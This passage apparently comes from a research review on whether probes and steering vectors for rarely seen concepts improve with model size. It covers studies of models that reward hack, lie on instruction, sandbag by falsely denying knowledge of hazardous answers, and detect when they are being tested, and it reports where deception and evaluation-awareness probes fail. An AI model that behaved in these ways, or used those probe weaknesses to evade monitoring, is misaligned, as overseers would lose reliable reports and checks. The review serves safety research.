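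For rarer concepts, the evidence comes from behaviour. Tice and colleagues took the model trained without text about AI and trained it on one billion more tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI systems. Its rate of misaligned choices fell from 31% to 3%. A model can therefore learn how AI systems are supposed to behave at the very end of training, even if it saw little about them earlier. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that documents about a model's intended values changed what the model learned from the same later training.

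But a model can learn to describe an idea without using it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even in debates and under adversarial prompting, but it still became more broadly misaligned once it learned to reward hack.

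O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to teach a model a concept that pretraining could not have included. They added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model and trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which the new token marked a setting where AI systems may misbehave. They then trained the model to give dangerous advice with the token in its instructions, and tested it without the token. It gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same instructions but not trained on the documents. The token had therefore acquired a meaning that influenced later learning, although the model still sometimes misbehaved without it, and prompts similar to those used in training could bring the bad behaviour back.

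The method didn't work reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to the training settings. If larger models simply needed less exposure to learn a concept, the 550-billion-parameter model should have learned this one more easily.

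## Whether probes and steering vectors improve with model size

If a probe or steering vector is unreliable because a smaller model encodes the concept poorly, a larger model's better encoding makes it more reliable. The better encoding does not help if the cause is that researchers estimated the direction badly.

### Three causes of failure

A probe or steering vector may fail on a rare concept because the model has no usable direction for it, because interference blurs the direction, or because the labelled examples are poor. Only the first two causes can depend on how often the concept appeared in pretraining.

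| Cause | Likely sign |
|---|---|
| No usable direction | A linear probe fails however many good examples it trains on |
| Direction blurred by interference | A linear probe stops improving with more examples, but a decoder that accounts for other features does better |
| Too few labelled examples | The estimated direction keeps changing as researchers add examples |
| Unrepresentative labelled examples | The probe works on text like its training examples and fails on other text |

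The number of examples needed depends on how much the concept stands out from everything else in the activations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* measures this with a signal-to-noise ratio, R, which is the squared distance between the average activations of the positive and negative examples, divided by the total variance within the two groups. Across 38 datasets and six models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, R correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the resulting vector steered the model.

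With n examples in each group, the error in the estimated direction has a squared length of about the total variance divided by n. In thousands of dimensions, a random error is nearly perpendicular to the true direction, so the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is about

√(nR / (1 + nR)).

If R is 0.02, the cosine is 0.41 with 10 examples of each kind, 0.82 with 100 and 0.98 with 1,000. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real models. It compared steering vectors computed from small random subsets of a dataset with the vector from 500 samples, and found that less steerable datasets needed more samples before the vector stabilized.

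Extra width may not reduce the number of examples needed. In the earlier example, the 100 other active features add a total variance of about 100 to each group at any width, because extra dimensions spread the variation out without reducing it. R is then about 1/200, and reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 850 examples of each kind, whatever the width. A wider layer would still make the finished probe more accurate. In a synthetic test with a known true direction, *Signatures of Steerability* similarly found that R had almost no correlation with the largest overlap between features (−0.01), but a correlation of 0.91 with the accuracy of the estimated direction.

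More examples don't help if they are unrepresentative. If every example of deliberate underperformance comes from a maths test, the estimated direction will partly encode maths, however many examples there are.

### Steering across model sizes

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared five Pythia models on 23 concepts. Each concept had two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with about the same number of prompts for each.

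Billa's linear accessibility score is computed by applying the model's own output layer directly to the activations at a given layer, skipping any layers in between. The score is the share of prompts for which the correct answer then ranks first. Billa counts a concept as steerable if its score exceeds 0.1 at any layer. Across five models from several families, a concept's highest score correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering on it.

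| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable concepts, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean accessibility score | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Mean rise in the target word's probability when steered | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

With the same exposure at every model size, the number of steerable concepts rises from 5 to 9 and levels off at 2.8 billion parameters. But this count is based on the accessibility score, not on steering itself. The measured effect of steering rose 3.4-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but it was highest in the 410-million-parameter model, so the entire increase came between the two smallest models.

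The accessibility score may also rise because larger models answer more prompts correctly. On a different set of tasks in Gemma-2-2B, the score was between 0.47 and 0.95 for prompts the model answered correctly, but at most 0.17 for those it got wrong. A low score also doesn't mean a concept is rare. The score for "dangerous" against "safe" was zero in Gemma-2-2B, although both words are common.

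Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found no significant trend in the effect of steering with model size across Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They steered 24 concepts, including cities, people, objects, animals and abstractions. With a typical setup, the effect appeared to grow steadily with size. However, that setup steered some models more strongly than others, because adding the same multiple of a raw steering vector shifted the activations by 12% to 27% of their length, depending on the model.

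Wu and colleagues then scaled every steering vector to a fixed fraction of the activations' length. They chose the layer and steering strength using some concepts and tested them on others. They also checked that random directions didn't have the same effect, and that a direction for a competing concept had the opposite effect. Across the models, between 71% and 100% of concepts passed, and this share didn't steadily rise or fall with model size.

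The average effect, measured as a change in log-probability, rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The models span about 4.5 doublings, so the interval is consistent with anything from a small fall to a rise of about 3.3 across the full range of sizes. A rise of 3.3 would be large, since the effect was between 4.5 and 7.1 in four of the five models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The audit therefore removes the evidence for a trend, but it doesn't rule one out.

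The Pythia and Qwen3 results don't necessarily conflict. Most of the Qwen3 models are larger than the size at which Pythia's results levelled off, and even the smallest probably trained on far more text than any Pythia model. Steering may improve with size among very small models and then change little. Billa's steering measurements also used raw vectors and changes in probability, two of the choices that Wu and colleagues found can contribute to a false trend.

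Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards and away from refusing harmful requests. Steering seemed to have less effect in the larger models, and an exponential curve fitted the decline. But the curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three models, so it could match almost any decline. The researchers also didn't scale their vectors to the length of each model's activations, which can make the effect falsely appear to shrink or grow with model size.

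### Why a good probe can steer badly

Billa also trained ordinary linear probes on Gemma-2-2B. They were more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at the early layers had no effect. For sequences such as "January, February, March", steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

Billa attributes the probes' accuracy to their 2,304 inputs, which let a probe separate almost any two groups. This can't fully explain the accuracy, because the probes were scored on prompts left out of their training. The words of a prompt probably reveal its answer before the model has computed it. Uneven groups may also have inflated the accuracy. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November", so if the probes used the same groups, always predicting "not November" would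 be 98% accurate.

Even a probe that detects the right concept may give a poor direction for steering. Suppose a concept adds 2 to one entry of the activation vector and 1 to another. Other features make the first entry vary a lot (a variance of 4) and the second very little (0.04). If the entries vary independently, the best probe weights each entry by its change divided by its variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 25, so it relies almost entirely on the second entry. If later layers depend mainly on the first entry for the concept, steering along the probe's direction will do very little. Adding the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, (2, 1), changes both entries as the concept does.

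Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three models with about 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared steering effects at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text. They measured probing performance with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

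The best probing directions had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference between averages. For truthfulness, however, the best probing direction steered 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference between averages. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. Directions closer to the difference between averages worked better for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Because each model came from a different family, these results can't show a trend with size, but they mean that better probes in larger models wouldn't guarantee better steering.

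### Probes for truth and recall

Three studies each report probe results for several sizes of model from one family. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) examines probes for predicting whether a model is about to recall a fact correctly. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examines probes for detecting when a model lies on instruction. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) examines probes for telling tests of a model from its ordinary use.

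| What the probe detects | Models | AUROC, smallest model to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recall | Pythia 70M, 1.4B, 6.9B, 12B | 0.55, 0.84, 0.86, 0.85 |
| Lying, in the model's usual style | Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 1.00 in all four |
| Lying, in eight other styles | Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 0.65, 0.76, 0.61, 0.49 |
| Being tested | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
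| Being tested | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |
| Being tested | Llama 3.2 1B, 3B | 0.87, 0.69 |

The recall probes used Pythia's activations from just before the model output an attribute of a film, song, city or footballer. They performed barely better than chance in the smallest model and much better at 1.4 billion parameters, but performance changed little beyond that size. A model may need some minimum size to encode whether it can recall a fact.

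Whether probes appear to get worse, plateau or improve with model size can depend on how they are scored. Tamoyan and colleagues labelled each fact by whether the particular model knew it, so each model had a different test. Between 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, but the baseline accuracy fell further, from 80% to 67%, so the probe's advantage grew from 3 to 12 percentage points.

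Early evidence from probes for truth was more encouraging. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that these probes transferred better between topics in larger Llama 2 models. In the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on comparisons between numbers were over 95% accurate on Spanish–English translations. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) also notes that true and false statements were less clearly separated in the smaller of its Gemma and Qwen models, which had 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

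These results could mean that larger models represent truth more generally, or only that they have learned more of the facts. Even a more general representation may not cover every kind of statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer could fall to chance when checking a statement required counting over a list of more than two items.

### Probes for deception

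The two comparisons of deception probes gave conflicting results for small models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen 2.5 models to argue for either the right or the wrong answer to a question. Probes on the arguments were no more accurate than chance in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70% to 80% accuracy in the larger models, which had up to 14 billion. Kumar's probes were nearly perfect even in a model with 1 billion parameters.

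Kumar's test was probably much easier. Its deceptive examples came from system prompts telling the model to lie, and the probes seem to have detected those instructions. The model gave the correct answer anyway in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, and in the two models Kumar checked, the probe scored these examples as highly as successful lies. In the Qwen test, a small model may not have known which answer was wrong, so the probe may have had no deliberate deception to detect. Larger models also followed the instructions better. An evaluator judged 67% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's arguments to be deceptive, compared with 79% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

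When Kumar's models had to answer in styles such as pirate speech or slang, the probes did worst in the largest model. Kumar attributes this to narrow training examples. Larger models follow style instructions more closely, which changes the surface features that a narrowly trained probe relies on. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training examples, the probes' AUROC on the other four was 0.98 at both 4 billion and 27 billion parameters.

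Much of that recovery came from the second experiment's use of a different layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, rather than from training the probe on more styles. At the new layer, the probe trained without the extra styles had an AUROC of 0.92 on the four held-out styles, up from 0.49 in the first experiment. Adding the extra styles raised it by only 0.06. Kumar selected the layer while training on the more varied examples, so they may also have helped by influencing that choice. Either way, the model's activations contained information that the first probe missed.

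Probes also transferred poorly between kinds of deception. Kumar trained them on false factual answers, deceptive characters, or statements that contradicted the model's own beliefs, and tested each on the other two. The average AUROC was 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42 from the smallest model to the largest, so larger models didn't yield a general deception detector. Models may not have a general deception feature. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that we should expect simpler kinds of deception to use separate mechanisms.

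Kumar planned to include sandbagging but dropped it because the models rarely complied with instructions to underperform. The closest test is in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by language models. In one of its datasets, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although they have been shown to know them. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of only 0.12 on these lies in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. A similar probe at a middle layer usually ranked the lies as more deceptive, but it caught none of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

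These lies are hard to detect because "I do not know the answer" can be a lie or the truth. Al Zami and colleagues therefore looked for a direction that represents whether the model knows the answer. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and followed each with the same scripted denials. The resulting direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. This is an example of detecting a rare concept through a more common part of it. But the study tested only one model size from each family, so it doesn't show whether the method improves with scale.

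### Probes for evaluation awareness

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claims that probes for evaluation awareness improve as a power law in model size. The study covered 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Its main analysis excluded Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, on the grounds that they might have seen the benchmark in training. Of the remaining families, only Gemma 3 was tested at more than two sizes.

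Manek used the same method on more sizes from each family, including Qwen, and found that AUROC did not rise consistently with model size. Two checks gave no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the test. With 200 test prompts of each kind, sampling error is roughly ±0.05 for each AUROC, so some of the variation among the Qwen models may be noise. Sampling error is too small to explain the fall from 0.76 to 0.59 in Gemma 2. When Manek asked the Gemma 2 models directly whether each prompt came from a test, their accuracy also fell, from 77% to 51%.

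The labelled examples are also a problem here. Both studies estimated the direction from 203 pairs of multiple-choice prompts, some of which asked outright whether the model was being evaluated, and then tested it on prompts such as a request for a lecture on project planning. Manek also took the direction from the activations at the answer letter but averaged the readings over every token of the test prompt. A low score could therefore mean that a larger model encodes the difference in another way, and the format of the prompts could produce a high score. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest AUROC, 0.87, but was right only 51% of the time when asked directly.

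### Models trained to be interpretable

Guide Labs, a developer that builds interpretability into training, reports the most optimistic results. Its *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) found that larger models detect concepts more accurately and separate them more cleanly, and that more training text brings each concept's direction closer to its human label.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with a library of over 33,000 concepts. They then added a module just before the output layer and trained it to detect those concepts and to keep their representations distinct from the rest of the activations. The trends they report held across a thousandfold range of computing power.

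These results show that developers can train models to represent concepts linearly, and that these representations are better in larger models. They don't show that ordinary training has the same effect, and Guide Labs attributes the results to its training method. The labels also provide thousands of examples during training, which removes much of the problem of estimating a direction afterwards.

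Average scores could also hide failures on rare concepts. If the detection score is ordinary cross-entropy averaged over concepts, a detector that learned only each concept's frequency would have a loss of about 0.33 on a concept found in 1 in 10 passages, but only 0.001 on one found in 1 in 10,000. The average could therefore improve a lot even if the detector learned nothing about the rarest concepts.

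### What a direct test would need

The steering comparisons for Pythia, Qwen3 and Llama 2 don't sort concepts by how often they appeared in training, and neither do the probe comparisons for truth, recall, deception and evaluation awareness. Guide Labs has the labels to do this, but its published scaling laws describe averages over the whole library. The toxicity experiment varied frequency but used only one model size. No one seems to have tested directly whether larger models have linear representations of rare concepts that smaller models lack.

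Pythia, the best candidate for measuring the threshold, would also suit this test. Researchers could count how often each concept appears in the training data, train every probe on the same number of varied examples, and measure detection and steering separately. If the blind-spot claim is right, probes and steering vectors should work for rarer concepts in the larger models than in the smaller ones, and should improve most for concepts too rare for the smallest models to encode.
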